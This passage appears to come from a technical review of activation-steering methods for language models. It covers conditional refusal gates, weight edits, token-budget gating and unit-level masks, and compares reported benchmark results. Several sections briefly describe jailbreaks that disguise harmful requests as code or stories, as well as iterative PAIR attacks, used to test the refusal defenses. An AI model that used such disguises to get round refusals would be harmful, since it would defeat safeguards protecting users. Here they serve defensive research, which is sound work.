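The evidence for adjusting the steering strength is mixed. When Gan and colleagues kept the trigger but fixed the strength, the product score for open-ended answers rose from 80.6% to 82.1%, but the main multiple-choice score fell from 48.7% to 43.0%. Open-ended answers evidently benefited from the choice of when to steer but not from adjusting the strength.

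Results were similar for thresholds (β) between 0.3 and 0.5, but the product dropped sharply at 0.6. This was probably because the gate missed more errors, since a higher threshold makes it fire less often. Gan and colleagues instead suggest that excessive intervention caused the drop.

### Reading the trigger from a cleaner signal

CAST reads its trigger from the residual stream. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) object that this signal mixes the outputs of all earlier layers with information that attention brought in from earlier tokens. A gate that reads it may therefore react to the wording or context of a request as well as its purpose. In one example, CAST made a model refuse an arithmetic problem about how many grams of chips a person could eat within a calorie limit.

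To fix this, they read only the MLP output. Earlier research describes the MLP as a kind of memory, in which each hidden unit responds to a pattern in its input and writes associated information into the residual stream. If a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) disguises a harmful request as code or a story, the units that respond to the underlying subject may still be active.

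This separation is only partial, because the MLP computes its output from the mixed state. Reading the MLP output is worthwhile only if it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better in practice than the mixed state does.

The method, FGAS, averages the MLP output at one middle layer over all the prompt's tokens and uses PCA to reduce it to 96 dimensions. It then compares the result with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt from the training data, 505 of each. The gate opens if

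cos(q, μ_harmful) − cos(q, μ_harmless) ≥ θ

where q is the new prompt's reduced vector. Like CAST, FGAS makes one decision per prompt and chooses its layer and threshold by F1 score.

Luo and colleagues tested it against five kinds of jailbreak. They also measured the models' usefulness by averaging four scores: willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, instruction following, knowledge, and arithmetic.

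| Model | Measure | Unsteered | CAST | FGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | Attacks blocked | 66.4% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Phi4-mini | Usefulness | 83.3 | 74.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | Attacks blocked | 44.0% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | Usefulness | 82.9 | 60.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Attacks blocked | 44.0% | 92.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Usefulness | 89.0 | 85.0 | 87.4 |

CAST and FGAS blocked a similar share of attacks on two of the three models, but they differed more in false alarms. On Gemma3-4B, CAST cut accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems from 84.7% to 24.7%, while FGAS left it at 84.3%. On ordinary instructions, FGAS still lowered the win rate against a reference model by 4 to 4.5 points on all three models.

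CAST and FGAS differ in more than the signal they read, so comparing them can't settle the objection by itself. A better test is to keep FGAS the same but feed it residual-stream activations instead of the MLP output. Luo and colleagues tried this with the average over all tokens and with the last token alone, and both versions did worse than the MLP output. Removing the PCA step or replacing the comparison of averages with a single direction also hurt performance, so the improvement over CAST probably has several causes.

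FGAS was less sensitive to its threshold, at least on Qwen3-8B, where moving θ between −0.01 and 0.03 made little difference. It also blocked most attempts by PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's replies. Luo and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. (Other designs look for a cleaner trigger in SAE features.)

### Moving the decision into the weights

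All of these gates need extra code that runs alongside the model. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ask whether editing the weights can produce the same selective refusals without a gate.

Kasliwal and colleagues first look for the parts of the model that matter most for refusing. They run the same harmful prompt with a refusing opening and with a complying one, and estimate how much each MLP output channel contributes to the difference in next-token probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they select 25,395 of 126,976 channels, which they call a circuit. The weights attached to these channels make up less than 5% of the model.

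They then train two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, changing only the selected weights. One copy learns to refuse and the other to comply. The difference between the copies is a steering vector for weights, which they add to the original model at a chosen strength:

θ_new = θ_original + α (θ_refuse − θ_comply)

Here θ stands for the weights, not a threshold. The edit is sparse, but it acts on every token of every prompt, so any selectivity has to come from how the edited weights respond to different activations.

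Kasliwal and colleagues used the five categories of Lee and colleagues and six Llama and Gemma models. These are the refusal rates for crime planning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Steering on every prompt | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| CAST | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Weight edit without the circuit | 86.0% | 15.4% |
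| Circuit-restricted edit | 83.6% | 2.6% |

Here CAST and the circuit-restricted edit performed almost equally, but the edit avoided CAST's worst failures. On Llama-3.2-1B, CAST's crime gate led the model to refuse 48.6% of harmless prompts, the same as steering with no gate. On Llama-3.2-3B, with CAST's gate for sexual content, the model refused only 9.8% of the prompts it was meant to refuse. Across all 30 combinations of model and category, the edited models refused between 0.6% and 15.8% of harmless prompts.

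The comparison is limited because Kasliwal and colleagues chose the edit's strength under a cap on refusals of harmless prompts, but describe tuning the other methods to reach a similar rate of refusals of harmful prompts. They also ran each experiment with only one random seed. The edit was weak on health and legal prompts, where refusal rates on the target category were as low as 14.2%. Unmodified models rarely refuse these subjects, so the edit may have little existing refusal behaviour to strengthen.

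The choice of channels mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unrestricted edit changed the same type of weights but made the model refuse six times as many harmless crime-related control prompts. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited the lowest-ranked channels instead, refusals of harmful crime-related prompts still rose from 42.2% to 65.0%, so the highest-ranked channels were more effective but not the only ones that could change refusals.

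The edits were also less specific to a category than CAST's rules are meant to be. On Sorry-Bench, the Llama model edited to refuse crime planning also refused 100% of prompts in a group related to legal advice, up from 65%, and 90% of health prompts, up from 50%. On average, the circuits for two categories shared more than half of their selected channels, counted by position, which may explain why refusals spread to other categories. This spread is useful if the aim is general safety, but not if an operator wants to block one subject and allow related ones.

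The models mostly kept their general abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K scores within 2.5. The largest loss was in following precise instructions, where accuracy on one test fell from 73.9% to 65.4% after the edit for sexual content. Once the edit is in place, it adds no computation to each reply, but an operator can't switch it off for one user or adjust a threshold without loading different weights.

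### When harm appears late in a reply

CAST and FGAS set the gate once, based on the prompt. If a prompt looks harmless and the gate stays closed, it remains closed for the whole reply, even if the reply becomes obviously harmful at token 200. This matters little when the request itself is harmful, as in nearly all of their tests, but it matters more when the model introduces the harm.

If DSAS's probes detect the problem at token 205, it can still steer from token 206 onwards, but the harmful tokens already written stay in the reply. FASB would keep the first 195 tokens and rewrite the rest, removing all the harmful tokens. If it detected the problem at token 230, it would go back only to token 220 and leave about 20 harmful tokens in place. De Negri and colleagues found an even longer delay with one of their probes for repetition loops.

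The most direct evidence on timing comes from TruthfulQA, where Gan and colleagues changed when FASB decides and where it starts steering:

| Version | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.5% |
| Decide during the answer, without going back | 62.1% |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.6% |
| Decide during the answer and go back 10 tokens | 80.6% |

Steering late without backtracking was worse than not steering. The model had probably already made the false statement, so steering could only disturb what followed. Deciding whether to steer based on the question was less accurate but early enough to help. Token gates don't always need to backtrack, since DSAS reduced toxicity without doing so. Its soft gate can start to open on the prompt or at the first suspicious word, while FASB waits until its score crosses a threshold. A false answer may also be harder to correct partway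 through than a toxic one.

The edited weights process every token, so there is no gate that could open too late. But Kasliwal and colleagues trained the edit on the openings of refusals, placed directly after harmful prompts, so the training mainly taught the model how to begin a reply. They did not test whether an edited model would stop partway through a reply that had started harmlessly.

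## Choosing which tokens to steer under a fixed budget

The gates in the previous sections differ in both where and how often they fire, so one may beat another because it picks better tokens or just because it steers a better number of them. Giving every gate the same budget (the share of tokens it steers) rules out the second explanation. It also allows a comparison with steering the same share of tokens, chosen at random, which is a baseline that MAT-Steer's token-selection table lacked.

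### Random gating

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues test two random gates. Stochastic Token Steering (STS) adds the steering vector at each token independently with probability p. Stochastic Block Steering (SBS) makes one draw per reply, steering all of the first 32 or 64 tokens with probability p and none otherwise. Neither gate needs training or uses any information from the model. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to continue toxic prompts less toxically, or neutral prompts in a fearful or sad tone.

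On both models, steering only a fraction of the tokens recovered most of the effect of dense steering and damaged fluency less.

For Gemma 2 2B, they also report the share of tokens that each gate actually steered. Replies could run to 128 tokens, so SBS steers far fewer tokens than STS at the same p. Both effects in this table are changes in a classifier's average probability:

| Gate | p | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
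|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| STS | 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| STS | 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| STS | 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| SBS, 64 tokens | 0.5 | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| SBS, 64 tokens | 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| SBS, 32 tokens | 0.5 | 13% | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| SBS, 32 tokens | 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

Steering 11% of tokens at random gives nearly half the toxicity reduction that steering 87% does, but less than 5% of the increase in fear. Steering a few tokens is apparently enough to turn a continuation away from insults, whereas nothing in a neutral text leads toward fear, so the steering has to continue.

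The SBS rows also give some evidence of which tokens matter. SBS steers only some replies, so dividing its average effect by p gives a rough estimate of the effect in a steered reply. For toxicity, the estimate is 0.21–0.26 with either window, so steering tokens 33 to 64 adds almost nothing. For fear, it is 0.08–0.10 with the short window and 0.15–0.18 with the long one.

By this estimate, steering the first 32 tokens of every reply would affect about 30% of all tokens and reduce toxicity by 0.21–0.26, compared with 0.193 for random gating at a similar budget. This is an extrapolation, since the table has no row for p = 1. In the existing rows, neither gate is consistently better at equal budgets, as Eshraghi and colleagues note.

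### Steering the least aligned tokens

A gate that reads the model's activations may do better than random gating. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues introduce two such gates and compare them with random gating, keeping the vector, its strength and the budget the same. Both gates measure a token's alignment with the target behaviour as the dot product h_t · u, where u is the steering direction. The direction is reversed if the aim is to suppress a behaviour, so a higher value is always better.

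The first gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers a token if

h_t · u ≤ τ

The threshold τ comes from calibration with steering switched on, as described earlier. CFP therefore uses its budget on the least aligned tokens, but it evaluates each token separately. It can't distinguish a single poorly aligned token in a good passage from one in a passage that has been going wrong for some time.

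The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. It borrows the design of a proportional–integral controller, the kind of feedback rule that a thermostat or cruise control might use. At each token it computes:

ŝ_t = (h_t · u − μ) / σ

e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_{t−1} + β e_t

p_t = p_0 + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t

The first line expresses alignment in standard deviations from its average on the calibration text. The second measures how far the token falls short of a chosen level s*. The third keeps a running average of these shortfalls, with β setting how quickly old ones fade. The fourth converts the current shortfall and the running average into the probability that CLABS steers the token, clipped to between 0 and 1. Calibration adjusts p_0 until the average firing rate matches the budget.

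Suppose κ_p = 0.4, κ_i = 0.3, β = 0.2 and p_0 = 0.2, and the current token falls short by 1. If all earlier tokens were exactly on target, ē_t is 0.2 and the gate fires with probability 0.66. If the three previous tokens also fell short by 1, and ē was 0 before them, ē_t is 0.59 and the probability rises to 0.78. CFP would treat the two cases identically.

### Steering where the model is uncertain

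Another theory is that steering matters most when the model is choosing between several plausible tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with entropy, which is higher when the probabilities for the next token are more evenly spread. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain, 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 1.39 for four. The paper's method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), steers only when entropy exceeds a threshold.

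SIA changes output probabilities instead of activations. A separately trained value model scores the ten most likely next tokens by how good a reply each could lead to. SIA then multiplies each token's probability by e^(cV), where V is the token's score and c is the steering strength, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Doing this at every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, so a sparse gate saves a lot of time. In activation steering, adding the vector takes almost no computation, so the reason to steer fewer tokens is to disturb the model less.

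Entropy works well as a gating signal when a value model adjusts next-token probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and the value model triples the odds of one, its probability rises to 75%. If that token started at 1%, the same tripling would raise it only to about 3%. A gate that stays closed when the model is nearly certain therefore loses little of the value model's effect. The effect of an activation change isn't limited in this way, since it can alter later tokens through attention even if the next token stays the same.

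Hu and colleagues compared entropy gating with random gating, a gate on the first tokens of the reply, and a gate based on how far back the model's attention reached. They tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using a reward model to score replies to harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Entropy gating gave the best results at nearly every rate, and random gating did poorly throughout. The first-tokens gate was competitive on harmful requests at low rates, but it soon stopped improving and did worse on ordinary instructions.

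In the larger tests, most models did best with 20–80% of tokens steered. The best entropy threshold was usually near 1, but harmful requests made the models more uncertain, so the same threshold steered a larger share of tokens on those requests. Fixing a separate budget for each kind of prompt would prevent this.

Eshraghi and colleagues used the entropy signal to build two gates for activation steering. One fires when entropy is high and the other when it has risen sharply since the previous token. They left out the value model, so they tested the signal and not SIA as a whole.

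### Results at equal budgets

The main comparison uses the same two base models and three targets as the coin-flip paper, and classifiers score toxicity and emotion. In all six model-target combinations, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than any other gate with the same budget. The two- to threefold advantage mentioned earlier, over both random gating and the entropy gates, appeared at the smallest budgets, with CLABS ahead of CFP.

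The gates converged as the budget grew. Larger budgets leave less room for difference, because two gates that each steer 90% of tokens must have at least 80% of all tokens in common, whereas two that each steer 10% may have none in common. With a moderate budget of about half the tokens, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect of dense steering on the emotions.

Eshraghi and colleagues also checked what steering did to ordinary replies, using 200 open-ended instructions from a set called AlpacaEval. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B with the toxicity vector and a 50% budget. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one:

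| Tokens steered | Perplexity | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| High entropy | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Rise in entropy | 29.4 | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| Random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |

CLABS and CFP barely affect fluency here, while random gating noticeably reduces it. But the gates may not have steered the same share of these replies. Eshraghi and colleagues report firing rates only for the toxicity and emotion prompts. If they used the same thresholds on AlpacaEval, a gate that detects toxic activations should have fired less often on its mostly harmless text, while a random gate would have fired at the same rate as before.

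The results at larger budgets fit this explanation. At a nominal budget of 80%, perplexity was 39.9 with random gating and 26.5 with CLABS, close to the 25.6 with random gating at 20%. A gate that stays closed on harmless text is useful in practice, but that is a different advantage from choosing better tokens at an equal rate.

A cleaner comparison comes from an ablation on the toxicity prompts, where every version had the same 50% budget and replies stopped at 64 tokens:

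| Version | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 8.4 |
| Random gating | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| CLABS with memory only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| CLABS with current alignment only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Full CLABS | 0.24 | 8.6 |

CLABS still does better on both measures, though the differences in perplexity are much smaller. Most of its lead over random gating comes from using the current token's alignment. Adding memory raises the toxicity reduction by only 0.03, and each figure varies by about 0.02 between random seeds.

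With the settings used in the experiments (κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2), memory of past shortfalls could add little. A long-running shortfall raises the firing probability by 1.2 times its size, compared with 1.04 times for a new one.

The size of the advantage over random gating also seems to depend on the setup. Random gating at this rate reduced toxicity by 0.12 in the ablation but by 0.237 in the coin-flip paper, with the same model and target. The coin-flip paper used longer replies and built and applied the vector somewhat differently. CLABS's twofold lead in the ablation may therefore not carry over even to a fairly similar experiment.

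Other reasons for caution are that both models are small by current standards and neither had been tuned to follow instructions. No people rated the replies for toxicity or emotion. The classifier that scored emotions had also selected the texts used to build the emotion directions, and CFP and CLABS use those directions to choose tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* shares all six of its authors with the coin-flip paper, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

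Choosing tokens well didn't stop every steering vector from making replies worse. When the researchers steered Gemma towards fear on AlpacaEval at a 50% budget, both judges preferred the unsteered replies more often than the steered ones, whichever gate was used.

### Acting before the uncertain choice

For the entropy gates in these tests, Eshraghi and colleagues used the entropy from the previous step. A model's uncertainty about the next token is known only after the last layer, but the steering vector is added at the sixteenth, so using the current entropy would have required running the model twice. The gate therefore turns on just after the model has chosen the uncertain token, and steering can affect later tokens but not that one.

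Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, accept the extra computation in Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST), their method for mathematical reasoning. When entropy exceeds a threshold, HEST deletes the current token's stored keys and values, edits that token's state at a middle layer and repeats the rest of the computation before choosing the next token. Zhang and colleagues note that the model is usually confident again one position later, which suggests that a gate with a one-step lag would miss many moments of high entropy.

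HEST also chooses the steering direction differently. Zhang and colleagues train a small probe to rank states by entropy, and the edit moves the current state towards states where the model is more confident. The direction depends on the current state, and the probe's training uses no information about whether answers are correct.

They compared places to intervene using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first three rows use the same probe and nearly the same size of edit. The last uses an ordinary fixed vector, about five times as large:

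| Where the edit acts | Tokens steered | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy tokens | 1.1% | 76.0% | +1.8 |
| Starts of reasoning steps | 1.4% | 73.8% | −0.4 |
| Every token | 100% | 74.0% | −0.2 |
| Every token, fixed vector | 100% | 72.4% | −1.8 |

The first two rows involve similar amounts of steering, so the difference is probably due to placement. But 2.2 points is only 11 problems, and the test used one model and one trained probe. With a smaller edit, chosen on separate problems, the average gain over three probes was 0.47 points. A larger test on all 5,000 MATH test problems gives more confidence that HEST helps. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.8%, with HEST correcting 134 wrong answers and making 86 correct answers wrong.

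The direction of the edit mattered as well as the choice of uncertain tokens. With the same gate and edits of similar size, the probe's direction raised accuracy by an average of 0.64 points across six combinations of model and test, while a fixed direction lowered it by 0.22. Even the successful edits changed the model's most likely next token at only 2.8–10.7% of the positions they steered.

HEST and the entropy gates of Eshraghi and colleagues differ in aim as well as timing. A wrong step in a calculation often begins with an uncertain choice, so entropy is relevant to the errors HEST tries to fix, but a model can generate an insult when entropy is low. Giving the toxicity gates HEST's second pass would show how much of their weakness comes from the delay.

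### The stability condition for CLABS

CLABS reacts to activations that its own steering has changed. Such feedback could make it overcorrect, steering too much and then too little. To find out when this happens, Eshraghi and colleagues use a simplified model of how alignment changes from one token to the next:

ŝ_{t+1} = φ ŝ_t + (1 − φ) β_0 + g m_t + noise

Here φ is the fraction of any deviation that carries over to the next token, and β_0 is the average alignment without steering. The gate's output, m_t, is 1 if the gate fires and 0 if it doesn't. In this equation, g is the amount by which one push raises the next token's alignment, rather than a gate as before.

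They prove that CLABS is stable in this model if

0 ≤ φ − gκ_p < 1

and

0 ≤ gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκ_p) / β

The first condition keeps the response to the current shortfall from causing an overshoot. The second limits how strong the response to remembered shortfalls can be.

With φ = 0.6, g = 0.5, κ_p = 0.4, κ_i = 0.3 and β = 0.2, φ − gκ_p is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which satisfies the first condition. For the second condition, gκ_i is 0.15 and the limit is 1.8 × 1.4 / 0.2 = 12.6, so CLABS is stable by a wide margin.

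The speed of recovery follows from the matrix that updates the current and remembered shortfalls together:

| | From e_t | From ē_t |
|---|---|---|
| To e_{t+1} | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| To ē_{t+1} | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Its eigenvalues are about 0.73 and 0.44, both below 1, so disturbances die out. The slower-decaying part shrinks by about 27% per token, so less than 5% of it remains after ten tokens.

This analysis applies only while the firing probability is strictly between 0 and 1. In the experiments, κ_p was 1, so a change of one standard deviation in alignment takes the probability from 0 to 1. If alignment roughly follows a bell curve, no more than about 38% of tokens fall within that range. For the rest, CLABS would either always fire or never fire, as CFP does. This would help explain why the two gates perform so similarly, and the theorem therefore describes only part of what CLABS does in practice.

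### Why stability doesn't explain the results

The same simplified model gives a surprising answer to the question of placement. Let p be the long-run firing rate and S the long-run average of ŝ. Averaging both sides of the equation removes the noise and gives

S = φS + (1 − φ)β_0 + gp

Solving for S gives

S = β_0 + gp / (1 − φ)

Average alignment depends on how often the gate fires but not on which tokens it steers. With φ = 0.6 and g = 0.5, a push raises alignment by 0.5 at the next token, 0.3 at the one after, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of 1.25. This total is the same whether the token is well or badly aligned. At a 30% budget, random gating, CFP and CLABS would therefore all raise average alignment by 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375.

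Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that adding memory brings average alignment closer to the target level s*. In this model, memory can do so only by making the gate fire more often. For example, with s* = 0.75, β_0 = 0 and p_0 = 0.2, CLABS without memory fires at 33% of tokens and falls short of the target by 0.33. Adding memory with κ_i = 0.3 reduces the shortfall to 0.27 but raises the firing rate to 39%. Then lowering p_0 to 0.1 returns the firing rate to 33% and the shortfall to 0.33.

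The proof holds p_0 constant, whereas the experiments adjust it to keep the budget constant. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory therefore can't predict how the gates will rank. The differences they measured must arise because the same push has different effects at different tokens, which the simplified model leaves out.

Clamping is one reason steering moves some tokens more than others in these experiments. After each push, the researchers restore the activation's original length and then clamp its projection onto the steering direction to between 0 and 40. Ignoring the length correction, Gemma's fear vector, which has a strength of 30, moves a token from a projection of 5 to 35, a change of 30. A token that starts at 30 would reach 60, but the clamp stops it at 40, so it moves by only 10. CFP selects tokens like the first, while random gating wastes part of its budget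 on tokens like the second.

This may account for some of the advantage of CFP and CLABS, depending on how often tokens reach the limits. Removing the clamp would be a simple test, though it might also damage the text. In the coin-flip paper, perplexity on a sample of Gemma's replies rose from about 30 to 82 when the clamp, the length correction and a penalty on repeated words were switched off together.

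Behaviour may also depend nonlinearly on alignment. Under random gating, raising the share of steered tokens from zero to 11% reduced toxicity far more than later increases of the same size, while the effect on fear grew most with the last additions. If the first push in an insulting passage produces most of the reduction in toxicity, a gate that spreads its pushes over many such passages will reduce toxicity more than one that concentrates them in a few, even if both produce the same average alignment.

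### Fewer tokens, stronger pushes

A designer who steers fewer tokens can compensate by steering each one more strongly. In the simplified model, average alignment depends on the product of g and p, so halving the firing rate leaves average alignment unchanged if each push is twice as effective. The coin-flip experiments support this, since the best strength consistently rose as the firing rate fell. Steering fewer tokens more strongly leaves more tokens at their normal activations but moves each steered token further from its own.

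Hu and colleagues saw a related effect with SIA. When they steered every token, stronger guidance sometimes made replies to ordinary instructions much worse. With a sparse gate, the models could benefit from guidance that would have been too strong if applied to every token.

How much harder to push depends on which tokens remain. Zhu and Zhu derive a formula for replacing weak steering at many tokens with strong steering at one. For a single attention head, the strength needed at the one token is

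weak strength × (total attention on all the steered tokens) / (attention on the one token)

Suppose steering at strength 0.1 covers tokens that together receive 70% of a head's attention. If one of them receives 35%, steering it alone at strength 0.2 gives the same result. If it receives only 1%, the required strength is 7, which could easily ruin the text. This inverse scaling is exact only if steering doesn't change how much attention each token gets. On OLMo 3 7B, steering at the predicted strength reproduced the head's output under dense steering more closely than any other strength that Zhu and Zhu tried.

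They don't recommend this strength in practice, because imitating dense steering too closely could reproduce its damage. A head's attention also changes with each new token, so no single strength can match dense steering throughout a reply.

This trade-off affects the comparison of CFP and CLABS with random gating. Eshraghi and colleagues chose one strength for each model and target and used it for every gate at every budget. This isolates the effect of placement. But if the best strength rises as the budget shrinks, steering may have been too weak with every gate at the small budgets where their results differed most. Retuning the strength separately for each gate could narrow or widen the two- to threefold gap.

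### Spending the budget at the start

A simpler method is to steer only the first few tokens of a reply. Every later token can attend to them, and the answer is not yet settled when they are generated.

The second advantage is particularly clear when steering is meant to make a model reason before answering. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering features related to reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K problems. Intervening earlier consistently had a stronger effect. Without steering, the model's most likely first tokens included numbers such as "16", and some replies ended after about three tokens, before a later intervention could work.

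Zhu and Zhu found that steering only a short opening kept much of dense steering's control. On OLMo 3 7B, steering a longer opening increased refusals of harmful requests only modestly further and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro more. Across their five tasks, steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one but generally preserved less of the model's abilities.

In two of the tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem before giving its final answer either in a box or in plain text, so the effect of steering had to last through the reasoning. Steering at the start still influenced the format of the answer. Zhu and Zhu also tried weakening the steering gradually instead of stopping it, and two methods that adjust the strength automatically. Some of these gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

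Other evidence suggests that the opening tokens aren't always the best ones to steer. The first-tokens gate of Hu and colleagues did well only on harmful requests, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses. In the coin-flip experiments, steering within the first 32 tokens was enough to reduce toxicity but not to sustain fear. A gate that steers only the opening also can't address a problem that arises later, such as one caused by a document the model reads halfway through a task.

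Eshraghi and colleagues' matched-budget comparison did not include an opening gate, which steers only the first tokens of a reply. Their smallest budget, 10%, allows about 13 steered tokens in a 128-token reply, more than twice the five opening tokens that Zhu and Zhu found effective to steer. On toxicity, steering the first 13 tokens of every reply would be a tougher baseline for CLABS than steering 13 tokens chosen at random.

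## Choosing which units to change

When a token gate opens, most methods add the whole steering vector, including components that don't contribute to the target behaviour. The mask m in the gated equation limits the addition to some units.

### What changing one unit does

Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying an activation vector x by a weight matrix W. The result is a sum with one term per unit:

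Wx = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

Here W_i is the i-th column of the matrix, so each unit sets how much of one fixed column is added to the output. Suppose the output is a list of scores for the words "yes", "no" and "river", and the first two columns are (2, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 3). Raising the first unit by 1 raises the score for "yes" by 2 and lowers the score for "no" by 1. Raising the second unit by 1 raises the score for "river" by 3 and the other two scores by 1 each. A steering vector that raises both units by 1 adds (3, 0, 3) to the output, which raises the score for "river" as much as the score for "yes".

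Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue from this that any large set of activations mixes helpful, irrelevant and harmful units, so steering them together wastes much of the intervention. In a real model, only the last matrix produces word scores directly, and later layers transform what earlier columns contribute. To check whether the argument still holds, the researchers scaled up single units from one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat by factors from 10 to 100,000. As the factor grew, the model's next-token probabilities settled into a fixed pattern, and two different units led to two different patterns. At that extreme, one column outweighs everything else, so the test is better evidence that columns differ than that a realistic change to one unit has a predictable effect.

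### SADI: a mask from average differences

An earlier method, SADI, already used a mask of this kind. Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, start from pairs that join the same question to a right and a wrong answer. They average the difference in activations at the last token, set the mask M to 1 for the K elements with the largest average differences, and set it to 0 elsewhere. For a new input with activations A, the edit is

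A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

The intervention multiplies each selected activation by 1 + δ and leaves the rest unchanged. Because it doesn't use a fixed steering vector, the size of the change depends on the input. The main version selects whole attention heads. Two other versions select single units, either from the hidden states or from inside the MLPs.

Steering selected heads worked better than steering random ones on some tasks. On COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 70.8% unsteered, 78.8% with the selected heads steered and 72.4% with random ones. On Winogrande, a test of resolving pronouns, random heads did almost as well as selected ones (52.9% against 53.0%).

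SADI's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. On COPA, it ranged from 0% to 78.8% across 25 combinations of strength and number of heads. The scores that Wang and colleagues report for COPA and three other tasks are exactly the best values in their sweeps. They recommend choosing settings on validation data, but the match suggests that they chose these settings using the same questions they scored.

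### One unit against a whole head

Feng and colleagues used SADI to show how much units within one head can differ. They took a head in layer 27 of the same Llama model and tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

| What they steered | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.52% |
| The whole head, with Inference-Time Intervention | 71.56% |
| The whole head, with SADI | 73.70% |
| Unit 84 of the head alone | 74.53% |

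Steering some other units lowered accuracy. Steering four helpful units together worked better than steering unit 84 alone, and adding two harmful units to the four made the result worse. Results were similar for two more heads and two MLP layers.

Feng and colleagues seem to have picked unit 84 using the same questions that produced its score. They tried 32 of the head's 128 units, one in every four. The unsteered accuracy matches the one they report for the full test set of 3,270 questions, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the unit.

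Steering one unit beat steering the whole head by 0.83 points, or 27 questions. If all 32 units were as good as the whole head, and each edit changed whether the answer was right on 5% of the questions, chance differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The luckiest unit would then typically lead by half a point or more, so the result is weak evidence that one unit can beat a whole head. The 4-point gain over no steering, or 131 questions, is too large to explain by a lucky choice of unit.

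Even a real gain in accuracy could come from a general shift towards "yes", because raising unit 84 promotes that word and suppresses "no". If the unsteered model answers "no" too often, any push towards "yes" will raise its accuracy without making it better at distinguishing questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". Measuring accuracy separately on the two kinds of question would show whether this happened.

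### AUSteer: counting instead of averaging

AUSteer, the method that Feng and colleagues build on this idea, doesn't choose units by their test scores. It uses up to 1,000 pairs of good and bad examples and counts how often each unit is higher in the good one. If r⁺ is the share of pairs in which unit i is higher in the good example, and r⁻ is the share in which it is lower, the unit's score is

s_i = max(r⁺, r⁻)

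Activations tend to grow in later layers, so a ranking by average difference favours those layers, while a count has the same scale in every layer. Suppose that over four pairs one unit differs by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and another by 8, −1, 6 and −2. The second unit has the larger average difference, 2.75 against 0.175, so SADI's rule would rank it first. AUSteer would rank the first unit higher, because it gives that unit a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.5, the lowest possible without ties.

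AUSteer then ranks the units across all layers, keeps at most 100, and rescales each one:

x̂_i = (1 + γ_i) x_i

where γ_i is αr⁺ if the unit is usually higher in good examples, and −αr⁻ otherwise.

One version of AUSteer selects units from attention heads and the other from MLPs. The table gives average accuracies on three commonsense and two arithmetic tests:

| Method | Units changed | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
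|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 56.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| SADI, whole heads | 128 or 256 per head | 59.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
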